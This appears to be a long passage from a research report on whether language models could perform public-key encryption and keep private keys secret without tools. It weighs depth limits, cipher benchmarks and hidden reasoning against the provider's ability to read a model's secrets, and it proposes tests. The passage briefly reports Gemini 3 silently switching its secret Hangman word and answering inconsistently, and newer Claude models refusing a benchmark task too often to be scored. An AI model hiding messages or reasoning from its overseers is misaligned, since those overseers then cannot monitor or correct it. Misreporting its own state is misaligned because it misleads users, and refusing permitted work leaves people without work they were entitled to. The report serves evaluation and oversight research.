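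The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is shallow in this sense. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC⁰ circuits can reproduce one forward pass if the number of layers is fixed and the model's internal numbers gain digits only very slowly as the input grows. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) states that any problem proved to lie outside TC⁰ (strictly, outside the version in which a simple program can generate each circuit) would therefore be beyond such a model.

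Multiplication needs little sequential work. A circuit can compute all the single-digit products at once and then add up the columns, which threshold gates do quickly because they can count. Division took much longer to settle. Hesse, Allender and Mix Barrington's main theorem from 2002 puts it in TC⁰. Their 2014 *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* withdrew part of a corollary but left that theorem standing. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) relies on a stronger result from the same line of work, that constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply n different n-bit numbers together.

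A circuit can find such a long product by working with remainders. To multiply 4 × 6 × 9, it can compute the product separately modulo 5, 7 and 11, which gives remainders of 1, 6 and 7. The only whole number below 5 × 7 × 11 = 385 with those remainders is 216. Because each modulus is small, the circuit can look up discrete logarithms in a table and add them instead of multiplying, as Nguyen's small network did modulo 113. Longer products need more small moduli, but the circuit processes them all in parallel.

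### Repeated squaring and time-lock puzzles

Multiplication and division are both shallow, but modular exponentiation has to do them in sequence, because each squaring needs the remainder from the one before. Dividing only once, after computing the whole power, works for 5¹⁵, which has 11 digits. But a 617-digit number raised to a 256-bit power would have nearly 10⁸⁰ digits, so the calculation has to take remainders along the way.

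Square-and-multiply also includes extra multiplications, but *Delay Encryption by Cubing* (2022) notes that most of these can run in parallel, which leaves the squarings as the bottleneck. A circuit can combine a few squarings into one shallow block. For example, 11 squarings raise a 2,048-bit number to the power 2,048, which a shallow circuit can compute as a product of 2,048 numbers. A 256-bit exponent would then need about 24 such blocks instead of 255 squarings. The blocks must still run in sequence, and longer exponents need more of them, so this does not put exponentiation in TC⁰.

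Cryptographers have relied on the belief that there is no much better method. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) describes puzzles meant to keep an encrypted message unreadable until a chosen amount of time has passed. The solver has to square a number, then square the result, and so on for a set number of steps, taking remainders modulo the product of two secret primes. A thousand computers should finish no sooner than one computer of the same speed.

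Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With the textbook modulus 187, the maker can replace any exponent with its remainder on division by 160, which is 10 × 16. A thousand squarings raise a number to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which leaves a remainder of 96, so the maker can raise the number to the power 96 instead, using seven multiplications. This shortcut does not help with an ordinary RSA or Diffie–Hellman exponent, which is already short.

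The Register (2019) reported that a puzzle MIT set in 1999 had been solved. A programmer named Fabrot ran what he described as the same operation 79 trillion times over three and a half years. A company called Supranational was on course to finish in 61 days, using a chip it had optimised to do each squaring faster, but like Fabrot it still did the squarings in order.

No one has proved that repeated squaring must be done sequentially. A general speed-up, one that used no special properties of the numbers, would also give a better way to factor the modulus, which may explain why nobody has found one. But that argument applies to RSA-style moduli, whose factors are secret, and Diffie–Hellman normally uses a prime modulus. Some schemes assume that exponentiation in a large finite field, the setting of Diffie–Hellman, needs at least one sequential multiplication per bit of the exponent. Biryukov,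 Fisch and colleagues (2024) showed that the waiting time in these schemes can be reduced. Their result weakens the exact count, but the number of sequential steps is still far from constant.

### Complexity results from 2026

Nobody has proved that modular exponentiation lies outside TC⁰. Ordinary computers do it quickly, so a proof would show that some quickly solvable problems have no shallow circuits, which would be a major result. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that theorists have no strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three.

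AI systems settled many open problems in complexity theory during 2026, so older textbooks are a poor guide to what remains open. The most closely related results still leave open the question of how much sequential work one forward pass can do.

- In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve the logic problem 3-SAT. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, explains that the new algorithm covers that family of logic problems and not every problem in NP. It also concerns total running time, whereas the limit on a forward pass concerns depth.
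- OpenAI's release of 372 results earlier that month included a proof that random choices add no power to programs with very little memory. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, noted that the release did not settle P versus NP, or show that even a class of extremely hard problems needs large circuits.
- OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new lower bounds for the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers. These apply to circuits that add and multiply, not to threshold circuits.

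None of these places modular exponentiation inside TC⁰ or outside it.

### Storing the powers in advance

Exponentiation takes few sequential steps when the base and modulus are fixed, because the squarings can be done beforehand and the results stored. In *Efficient Networks for Quantum Factoring*, an ordinary computer prepares these powers, and the quantum computer only has to multiply together the ones it needs.

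In the toy exchange, the base 5 and the modulus 23 are public before anyone chooses a secret, so Alice can prepare the remainders for 5¹, 5², 5⁴ and 5⁸ in advance. They are 5, 2, 4 and 16. Her secret exponent, 6, is 4 + 2, so she multiplies the remainders for 5⁴ and 5² to get her public value, 4 × 2 = 8. Bob's secret exponent, 15, uses all four powers. The product of their remainders is 5 × 2 × 4 × 16 = 640, and dividing by 23 leaves a remainder of 19, which is his public value.

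For a 2,048-bit modulus and a 256-bit secret, the table would hold 256 numbers and take up 64 kilobytes. A model might learn it in training, or a tester could put it in the prompt, where it would fill about 53,000 tokens. An average secret would require multiplying 128 of the numbers together, followed by a single division, and both operations are shallow. Even multiplying the numbers in pairs would take at most eight rounds, compared with 255 squarings without the table.

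Preparing powers in advance doesn't work for the shared secret, because Alice doesn't know which number Bob will send. When his 19 arrives, she needs 19² and 19⁴, which leave remainders of 16 and 3 when divided by 23. Their product, 48, leaves 2, the shared number. With a modulus of 23 she could store the powers of every possible base, but that is impossible with a 617-digit modulus. A model could therefore, in principle, produce its public value in one forward pass and still have no known shallow way to compute the key. RSA key generation has a similar problem, since testing each candidate prime requires calculations with a new modulus, the candidate itself.

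### Lattice encryption

Lattice schemes avoid exponentiation, which makes them the strongest candidates for cryptography in a single forward pass. In a small example, all arithmetic is modulo 97 and the private key is (3, 5).

1. The owner publishes some samples. For the pair (10, 20), the owner computes 10 × 3 + 20 × 5 = 130, which leaves 33, adds an error of 1 and publishes (10, 20; 34). For (7, 4), the sum is 41 and the error is −1, which gives (7, 4; 40).
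2. The sender adds the two samples to get (17, 24; 74). To send a 0, the sender would leave this as it is. To send a 1, the sender adds 48, about half the modulus, to the last number. The total is 122, which leaves 25, so the message is (17, 24; 25).
3. The owner computes 17 × 3 + 24 × 5 = 171, which leaves 74, and subtracts it from 25. The result is −49, which is 48 modulo 97. That is closer to 48 than to 0, so the bit is 1.

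The two errors happened to cancel. If the sender had used only the first sample, decryption would have given 49, which still means 1. Without errors, Eve could recover the private key by solving two equations with two unknowns. She can break this example anyway, by trying all 9,409 possible keys or by adding the two samples and seeing that 25 is not 74. Real schemes have hundreds of unknowns and add fresh randomness to every message.

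A larger version needs more multiplications but hardly any more rounds. With 512 secret numbers, the owner can do all 512 multiplications at once, then add the products in pairs over nine rounds. No step squares an earlier result. Peikert and Tang provide some indirect support in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*, where they broke the assumption behind a lattice calculation that other researchers had proposed as unavoidably sequential. This does not show that every lattice calculation can be done in parallel.

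ML-KEM, the standard lattice scheme, takes more sequential steps than the example because each run of its scrambling routine has 24 consecutive rounds. The table compares the basic operations.

| Calculation | Shallow circuit known? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diffie–Hellman public value | Yes | Base and modulus are fixed, so stored powers work |
| Diffie–Hellman shared secret | No | The base arrives in the other party's message |
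| RSA encryption with exponent 65,537 | Yes | It takes 17 multiplications at any key size |
| RSA decryption | No | The base is new and the exponent is long |
| Basic lattice encryption and decryption | Yes | The products do not depend on each other |

### From theorems to actual models

The theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed. Any particular key has a fixed size, which a deep enough network can handle. For a modulus as small as 23 or 187, a model could store the answers instead of computing them.

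*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a model's depth as the number of simple two-input operations on the longest path through one forward pass. Its upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure and finds no depth above 17,000 among open models that reason in text. In its sample, depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over the years.

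By a rough count, squaring a 2,048-bit number and taking the remainder takes 40 to 80 sequential operations, so the 255 squarings for a 256-bit exponent would take 10,000 to 20,000. Today's largest open models perform about that many sequential operations in one pass, so depth alone does not rule out a full-size exponentiation. But most of that depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers inside each layer, and a model cannot freely use it for squaring instead.

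Experiments give much lower figures. He and colleagues trained small networks to follow a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and name the overall result, one of 60 possibilities. Without writing out intermediate steps, networks with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30 and those with eight layers about 110, however long the sequence was.

Even these figures probably overstate how many squarings a network could do. A network can merge neighbouring rearrangements into one, as in the rounds of pairwise addition, whereas merging two squarings gives a fourth power, which is harder to compute than either squaring. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies how shallow transformers learn shortcuts like merging rearrangements. General models also did far worse than the specialised networks. When He and colleagues described the same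 problem in words to Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, none scored above 3% without written reasoning, even with only four rearrangements.

Training may also fail to find a shallow circuit that exists. He and colleagues included a variant of the task that is provably shallow, so a network could in principle get every answer right in one pass. At 128 steps, their networks scored 25%, the score expected from working out the part of the answer that depends only on counting and guessing the rest. Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network failed in the same way at four-digit multiplication. The table above therefore shows where success is possible, but a "yes" in it is not evidence that any existing model can do the calculation.

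Looped transformers, a newer design, get more depth from the same layers by sending activations through one block of them several times before producing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, reports that OpenAI uses this method in part of GPT-6 Astra. Sheffield and colleagues quote the company's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Doubling the depth might double the number of squarings a model can fit in, which would make little difference. A model that fed its internal state back hundreds of times before writing anything could do much more sequential work, because each repetition would add depth.

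### What a written chain of thought adds

Each written token starts a new forward pass, so the number of layers no longer limits the whole calculation. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that can write roughly T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. When they trained networks on repeated modular squaring, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

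The number of steps has to grow with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a chain of thought adds little power if its length grows with the logarithm of the input length, but adds substantial power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. Exponentiation by repeated squaring needs the longer chain, because each extra bit in the exponent adds a squaring. If a model wrote down only the remainder after each of the 384 multiplications in a full-size exponentiation, it would need about 79,000 tokens. Each token is in theory a shallow function of the numbers already written, but producing it would require a 617-digit multiplication, which no model has come close to doing without writing out intermediate steps.

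The content of the chain matters as well as its length. Networks in a study by He and colleagues followed 128 rearrangements perfectly when they wrote each intermediate result. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing. Filler tokens let a model do more work in parallel but don't add depth. They could therefore help with the products inside a multiplication, as they seem to for some models, but not with a chain of squarings.

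### Testing for the depth limit

A tester can look for this limit by asking a model to repeatedly square a number modulo a fixed number and give only the final remainder.

1. Begin with one squaring and double the number each time, using fresh numbers. If depth is the obstacle, accuracy should hold up for a while and then fall to the level of guessing. If it fails at one squaring, the problem is the arithmetic itself.
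2. Check in software that the remainders don't settle down. Modulo 187, the successive squares of 11 are 121, 55, 33 and 154, and every later square is also 154. A model could give the right answer for a hundred squarings after doing four.
3. Compare a new base with one whose powers are in the prompt. A model that does much better with the powers supplied can probably multiply and reduce, and is failing at the squarings.
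4. Treat a score that never falls as a warning. The model may be reasoning out of sight or using a shortcut that would not work with a full-size modulus.

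## Turning text into numbers and back

Before a model can encrypt a word, it has to turn the word into a number. Afterwards, it usually has to write the result in a form that other software can read. A mistake in either conversion ruins the message, just as a mistake in the arithmetic does. Researchers have tested language models on codes and ciphers far more often than on modular arithmetic, so readers may mistake those scores for evidence about public-key cryptography.

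### From "Hi" to 18,537

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In the usual encoding, H is 72 and i is 105. Multiplying the first byte by 256 and adding the second joins them into one integer: 72 × 256 + 105 = 18,537. Each further character requires multiplying the total by 256 and adding the new byte. Dividing 18,537 by 256 gives 72 and a remainder of 105, which recovers the text. In Python, `int.from_bytes(b"Hi", "big")` does the first conversion and returns 18537.

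The integer must be smaller than the modulus, because decryption returns only a remainder. With the textbook modulus of 187, 18,537 (the integer for "Hi") leaves a remainder of 24, and the recipient could not tell from that what the sender meant. The sender would have to encrypt the H and the i separately. A 2,048-bit modulus has room for 255 bytes.

Keys and ciphertexts are usually shared as hexadecimal or base64 text. Hexadecimal writes each byte as two base-16 digits, so "Hi" becomes 4869. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters. The 16 bits of "Hi" split into 010010, 000110 and 1001. Two zeros complete the last group, giving the values 18, 6 and 36, which stand for S, G and k. An equals sign fills the empty fourth place, so the result is "SGk=".

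In both formats, each part of the output depends on only a few neighbouring bytes. Changing "Hi" to "hi" changes only one character of the base64, which becomes "aGk=", but it changes every digit of the integer, which becomes 26,729. A model can therefore convert to base64 in short, separate steps, but turning 256 bytes into a 617-digit decimal number by the schoolbook method takes about 240,000 single-digit multiplications, more than half the work of multiplying two 617-digit numbers. A model could avoid this conversion by doing all its arithmetic in hexadecimal, though it has probably seen far fewer examples of that.

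### Padding

Encrypting 18,537 as it stands would be insecure even with a full-size RSA key. The same message always gives the same ciphertext, so if Eve expects either "yes" or "no", she can encrypt both with the public key and see which one matches. A small public exponent makes the encryption even weaker. If the exponent is 3, the sender computes 18,537³, or about 6.4 trillion. That is far smaller than a 2,048-bit modulus, so Eve can recover the message by taking a cube root.

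The random padding that real RSA systems add prevents both attacks. A common method called OAEP scrambles the message together with random bytes, so encrypting "yes" twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts. It also includes fixed bytes, which the recipient checks after decrypting. With a 2,048-bit key and the hash function SHA-256, OAEP uses 32 random bytes and leaves at most 190 bytes for the message.

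To pad a message, an unaided model must also choose random bytes and compute hashes, both of which models do badly. By a rough count, OAEP needs 11 runs of a 64-round calculation, each at least as long as the MD5 calculation that gpt-oss-120b often failed to complete. A tester can check for missing padding by asking a model to encrypt the same message twice under the same key. If the ciphertexts match, the model either skipped the padding or reused its random bytes.

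Diffie–Hellman doesn't need this kind of padding because an ordinary cipher encrypts the message, but the two sides still have to write their public values correctly and read each other's.

### Tokens, letters and familiar codes

Language models have trouble with single characters because they read text in chunks called tokens. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives this as the reason models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that telling a model how each token is spelled made it better at counting letters, but the model still scored 0% at writing words backwards and kept giving the normal spelling.

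Encryption also produces unfamiliar tokens. The word "the" is usually one token, but a Caesar cipher that shifts each letter three places changes it to "wkh", which a tokenizer may well split. To decrypt it, a model has to know which letters each token contains.

Practice can make up for this. Moving letters back 13 places is no easier in principle than moving them back 12, but *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of messages with that shift and none with any other. Written reasoning later narrowed the gap. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on shifts of 12 and 13 when the hidden message was likely English text, but still did better with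 13 on less likely messages.

Base64 is also common online, and the blog post *LLMs Understand Base64* suggests that models learn it because it helps them predict the text of web pages. *Base64Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, tested models on encoding and decoding 1,700 strings, from common words to long random keys, with no tools and almost no room for reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right and GPT-5 got 65.8%. Several newer Claude models refused the task too often to receive a score.

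The results on random strings are the most relevant to keys, because a model can't have memorised such strings or guess them from context. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly encoded 42% and decoded 58% of random strings of about 130 characters. If its errors were spread evenly, it would correctly encode a 32-byte elliptic-curve public value about 81% of the time and a 256-byte Diffie–Hellman value about 18% of the time. Current models may be much better. In a control test in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), three of them recovered at least 86 of 87 messages from base64 and at least 53 of 56 from hexadecimal. A model that can write out its steps should also do better, because it can work on three bytes at a time. Encoding is probably the easiest part of the exchange.

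### Scores from Caesar to AES

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025) encrypted 501 texts in nine ways and asked seven models to recover them. The prompt did not name the method or give a key, but one version included a solved example of each method. The table shows how often three of the models recovered the text exactly with those examples. The last column shows how many tokens the encrypted text uses compared with the original.

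| Method | What it does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o4-mini | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | Shifts every letter by three | 99% | 90% | 90% | 2.5× |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet | 90% | 17% | 88% | 2.4× |
| Morse | Uses dots and dashes | 95% | 86% | 88% | 6.9× |
| Bacon | Writes each letter as five As and Bs | 1% | 0% | 0% | 7.9× |
| Rail fence | Rearranges the letters | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2.3× |
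| Playfair | Replaces pairs of letters using a keyword | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3× |
| Vigenère | Shifts each letter by an amount set by a keyword | 3% | 3% | 3% | 2.4× |
| RSA | Encrypts each character with a tiny key | 1% | 1% | 1% | 13.7× |
| AES | Standard modern shared-key cipher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.8× |

Morse code and the Bacon cipher both use a fixed code and take up a similar number of tokens, yet Claude scored 95% on Morse and 1% on Bacon. Maskey and colleagues attribute the gap to how often each code appears in training data.

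We can learn almost nothing about modern cryptography from the bottom two rows. Nobody can decrypt AES without the key, so any model should score 0% on it. The RSA items used a modulus of 3,233 and encrypted each character separately without padding, so every e became 1313 and every space 1992. The RSA encryption was therefore a substitution cipher with numbers for letters. The solved example in the prompt gave the numbers for 18 of the 26 lower-case letters. One ciphertext begins 2159 2170 1313 1992 281 2185 2160 2412, which anyone can decode as "The cour" by looking up the numbers in the example, without doing any arithmetic.

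On these items, the models therefore failed to use a lookup table, and the test gave them little space to do so. Replies were limited to 1,536 tokens, and copying an average RSA ciphertext alone took 1,309.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 2,358 problems using nine simpler ciphers. Each model saw three solved examples and had to work out the rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 45.1% right, the highest score, and o1 got 40.6%. Even some simple rules were hard for the models. When the cipher only swapped neighbouring characters, Claude got 6.9% right and o1 got 32.1%.

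### Recognising, applying and guessing

A model can score well on these tests by recognising the cipher, applying its rule accurately, or guessing the likely message. Of these skills, public-key cryptography requires only applying the rule accurately, since both parties already know the scheme and their own keys.

Language models can rely on details such as the filename to recognise a cipher. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS*, asked models which of seven modern ciphers had produced a file. The models were right 71.7% of the time when they could see such details, and 30.8% when they saw only the encrypted bytes, where chance is 14.3%. A low score on the bytes alone is no great weakness, because good encryption is supposed to look random.

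Li and colleagues told models which cipher they faced, partly separating the task of recognizing a rule from that of applying it. DeepSeek-R1 gained 31.8 percentage points, so finding the rule had been much of its difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 5.3. The models still had to find any key themselves, so the test did not measure only their ability to apply a known rule.

Guessing explains much of the remaining success. Li and colleagues noticed that models often wrote a synonym of the correct word, which no letter-by-letter method would produce. They then added noise to 40 very predictable messages before encrypting them. Claude's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%. McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern in o1, which decoded 92% of shift ciphers when the hidden text was very probable as English and 47% when it was very improbable.

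The wrong answers can look convincing. In Maskey and colleagues' test, GPT-4o mini turned "Patients with hypertension" into "patience with your expectations" and got the rest of the sentence right. Gemini 1.5 Pro turned a sentence about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9 into one about "the construction of blue box9". *Rashid* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 substitution ciphers of Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French text, and the model consistently treated the text as English.

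### Codebreaking in 2026

Newer models far exceed the 2025 scores. Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) found in *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* that GPT-5.2 could already do most of the work of reading old postcards written in simple ciphers. In September, GPT-6 Astra deciphered a military letter from 1809 that had no published solution. The text has about 1,300 signs of 155 kinds, and its cipher uses several signs for each common letter of the alphabet, which hides how often that letter occurs. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved historical ciphers, says that people using AI have cracked most of them since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*.

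Astra had outside help. It found a partial key through web research, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, and helped build a computer program to work out the remaining signs, according to Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026).

Carter Church, the engineer who gave Astra the letter, told Live Science that a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing coherent, historically consistent text. A codebreaker can therefore try a key, see whether words appear, and improve the key. A model computing a public value gets no such feedback, because right and wrong answers both look like random digits.

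### One wrong letter and one wrong digit

Five of the signs in the 1809 letter are still ambiguous, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, but historians can read it. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter separately, so one wrong letter in the ciphertext produces only one wrong letter in the message. A reader who sees "the attabk begins at noon" can easily correct it.

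RSA offers no such protection. The code for a capital X is 88, which the textbook key encrypts as 11. If the sender writes 12 instead, the recipient gets 177, which is not a letter in the basic character set. With a full-size key and padding, a one-digit error would almost certainly make the recipient's check of the fixed bytes fail, and the software would report an error instead of showing a slightly damaged message. A recipient with special software could try all 5,553 ways of changing one digit of a 617-digit ciphertext, but an unaided model could not realistically complete even one of those decryptions.

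A model can be accurate enough to decipher English but not to write the long numbers that public-key cryptography uses. If it gets 99% of characters right, a page of deciphered English will be readable. At the same accuracy, it will make about six mistakes in a 617-digit number, and the chance that it makes none is about 0.2%.

Poor cipher scores are more informative than good ones. A model that loses track of its position while shifting 100 random letters is unlikely to get through hundreds of multiplications of a 617-digit number correctly. Even a perfect score on English text may come from the model's knowledge of English rather than from shifting letters accurately.

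A more useful cipher test would give the model the method and the key, use random characters as the message, and count only exact answers. Repeating the test with ordinary sentences of the same length would show how much the model gains from guessing. For base64, a tester can also shuffle the 64 characters and put the new order in the prompt. The steps stay the same, so a large drop in the score would mean the model had relied on memorised pieces of ordinary base64.

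## Keeping a private key private from one message to the next

Even a model that made no mistakes in arithmetic or copying would have to keep its secret number until a reply arrived. In the toy exchange, Alice must still have her 6 to compute the shared number from Bob's 19.

Bob's job is easier because he already has Alice's 8 when he chooses his 15. He can compute his public value and the shared number, encrypt a message and send everything in one reply. He can then forget his secret unless he expects an answer. In RSA, also, only the key's owner has to hold a secret until the message arrives. At least one side always has to keep a secret from one message to the next.

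Ordinary software can store a private key in memory or in a file. A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change during a conversation, and the model starts each reply from the text the surrounding software gives it. An unaided model could therefore hold the key only in the visible conversation, in hidden reasoning, or in the activations it computes while reading that text.

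### A secret word in Hangman

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using a game in which a player guesses the letters of a host's secret word. The host has to choose the word before the first guess and answer every guess consistently with that word, without writing it where the player can see it.

They define a "public-only chat agent" as one whose replies depend only on the visible conversation:

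yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far, xₜ is the player's new message, yₜ is the reply, and π gives the probability of each possible reply. For any secret word s, the rules of the game determine one correct reply, R(s, Hₜ₋₁, xₜ). A good host has to meet two requirements:

- Hidden-state consistency: every reply is correct for one fixed word.
- Public underdetermination: until the rules settle the answer, the conversation fits at least one other word as well.

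The theorem is that no public-only agent can guarantee both. Suppose the board shows C_T, so that CAT and COT both fit, and the player guesses A. The host must say yes if the word is CAT and no if it is COT. But the conversation so far is identical in the two cases, so a public-only host, even one that chooses its reply at random, says yes with the same probability in both. To always answer correctly, it would have to say yes with probability 100% for CAT and 0% for COT.

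The proof shows that the host must fail for at least one of the possible words, but it need not fail for all of them. A host that chose CAT in every game would always answer correctly, and the conversation alone would not rule out COT, but anyone who had played with that host before would know the answer. The theorem therefore applies only to hosts that might choose different words.

### Forked conversations

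Baldelli and colleagues also tested four open reasoning models as hosts. A scripted player guessed letters for four turns, and the researchers then copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates all fitted the board and included the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes to its own word and no to the other four, and had not already given the word away. The table shows how often each model passed in 50 games.

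| What the model received at each turn | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Conversation and all its earlier hidden reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Conversation and private notes, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Conversation and private notes, updated when the model chose | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |

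The few passes in the first row may partly reflect predictable choices. GPT-OSS 120B picked "planet" far more often than any other word, and a model that chooses the same word each time can appear to remember it.

Four existing memory systems for language models scored between 0% and 14%, no better than the public conversation alone. They are designed to save facts from a conversation, so they recorded the letters the player had guessed but not the word, which had never appeared in the conversation.

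In a second game, the model played a patient with a secret illness. Even with the hidden reasoning kept, GPT-OSS 120B passed 54% of the time and Qwen3 32B only 16%. Qwen3 32B often named the illness, and revealing a private key in the same way would make the key useless.

The private notes were usually under 100 tokens long. A 77-digit elliptic-curve private key would take only about 26 tokens, so it would fit, although the model would have to copy every digit correctly. A separate program stored the notes, so this arrangement counts as aided, like the Tower of Hanoi system.

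The researchers tried the same game on commercial chatbots in November 2025. A summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that it had chosen GALAXY. When the player guessed A, the next summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A. When asked about this, Gemini offered to start again and publish a hash of the word, a value that is easy to compute from the word but hard to reverse. A hash would let the player detect that the host had changed its word, but it would not help the host remember the word.

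### From secret words to private keys

The application to keys is this report's own, not Baldelli and colleagues'. A public key resembles Gemini's hash because it commits its owner to one secret without revealing it. Once Alice has published 8, her secret must be 6, since no other exponent from 1 to 22 gives that remainder. The theorem requires a conversation that fits two different secrets, and this one now fits only one, so the theorem does not carry over to keys unchanged.

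A model that has forgotten its private key and sees only the public conversation has the base, the modulus, its own public value and Bob's. Eve has the same four numbers, so if the model could work out the shared number from them, Eve could too. With a full-size key, the calculation is too difficult for either of them, which is what protects the key.

A model that has lost its secret will probably make up another. If it now uses 7 instead of 6, it raises Bob's 19 to the power 7 and correctly finds a remainder of 15, but Bob's result is 2. Every line of the working is correct, so a tester has to check the new secret against the published value. That value is 8, but 5⁷ leaves a remainder of 17.

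With a toy key, a model can also succeed without remembering anything. It can list the powers of 5 until it reaches 8, as Eve did. A tester can separate memory from codebreaking by forking the conversation, as in the Hangman experiment:

1. Use a new modulus of at least six digits. Even a good shortcut for recovering the secret would then take up to about 2,000 multiplications, which would show in the token count.
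2. After the model gives its public value, copy the conversation several times. Send a different value from Bob in each copy, and ask for the secret in two or three others.
3. Check the answers in software. If the copies reveal different secrets, the model has lost the original. If they agree on a secret that fits the public value but a shared number is wrong, the arithmetic failed.
4. Repeat the test with the earlier reasoning withheld. A model that still succeeds is either recovering the key from its public value or choosing the same secret every time.

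### Internal state that anyone can recompute

A model might be able to hold the secret without writing it down. As it reads a conversation, it computes activations for every token, and the software usually caches some of these results to avoid recomputing them. The cache could in principle include a representation of Alice's secret number, 6.

But anyone who has the weights and the complete text can recompute the cache. The same weights and tokens give the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. The only other randomness is in sampling the tokens, and the sampled tokens are already in the text. An observer can then give Bob's 19 to their own copy of the model and ask for the shared number, without working out what the activations mean. The copy can answer if the original can.

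The same reasoning limits where an unwritten secret could come from. If the model computes the secret before the sampler picks the public value, the earlier text determines the secret, and anyone with that text and a copy of the model can predict it. If the sampler's draw determines the public value, that value may be unpredictable, but the model then has to derive the secret from it. Both the model and Eve could do this with a modulus of 23, but a full-size modulus would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. An unpredictable full-size key therefore has to get its randomness from tokens the model has written. This means no unaided model can keep a key secret from a company that holds both its weights and its complete text, including any hidden reasoning.

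A system that kept activations after deleting the text that produced them would be an exception, but the main providers describe systems that carry text forward. According to OpenAI's 2025 developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the system drops the reasoning from earlier turns, which changes the prompt, so it can't fully reuse its cached work. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, the company's server decrypts earlier reasoning to rebuild the prompt.

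### Three kinds of written reasoning

Suppose Alice is a model that takes instructions from a user, exchanges messages with Bob, and is run by a company, the provider. Her private key should be secret from the user, Bob and the provider. Even Bob needs only her public value, and if he learned her private key, he could read her exchanges with other people who used the same public value.

If the model's reasoning is visible, the key stays in the conversation, where the model can access it and the user and the provider can read it. Bob may not see the key if he receives only the finished messages.

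If the system hides the model's reasoning and discards it after each reply, the user and Bob can't see a key kept there, but the model loses it too. OpenAI does this by default for its models released before GPT-5.6, and Anthropic does the same for its older Opus and Sonnet models and all Haiku models up to Haiku 4.5. The provider could still read the key while the model was using it. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls its raw reasoning, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* recommends dropping that reasoning once the model has given its final answer.

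Newer systems often return hidden reasoning to the model. The provider encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which can't read it but sends it back with the next message. The provider then decrypts it and puts it into the model's prompt. Green (2026), in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, explains that the customer's software has to carry the history because many conversations have no permanent session on the provider's servers. The GPT-5.6 family uses earlier reasoning by default, as do Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5, later models in those lines, and the Fable and Mythos models.

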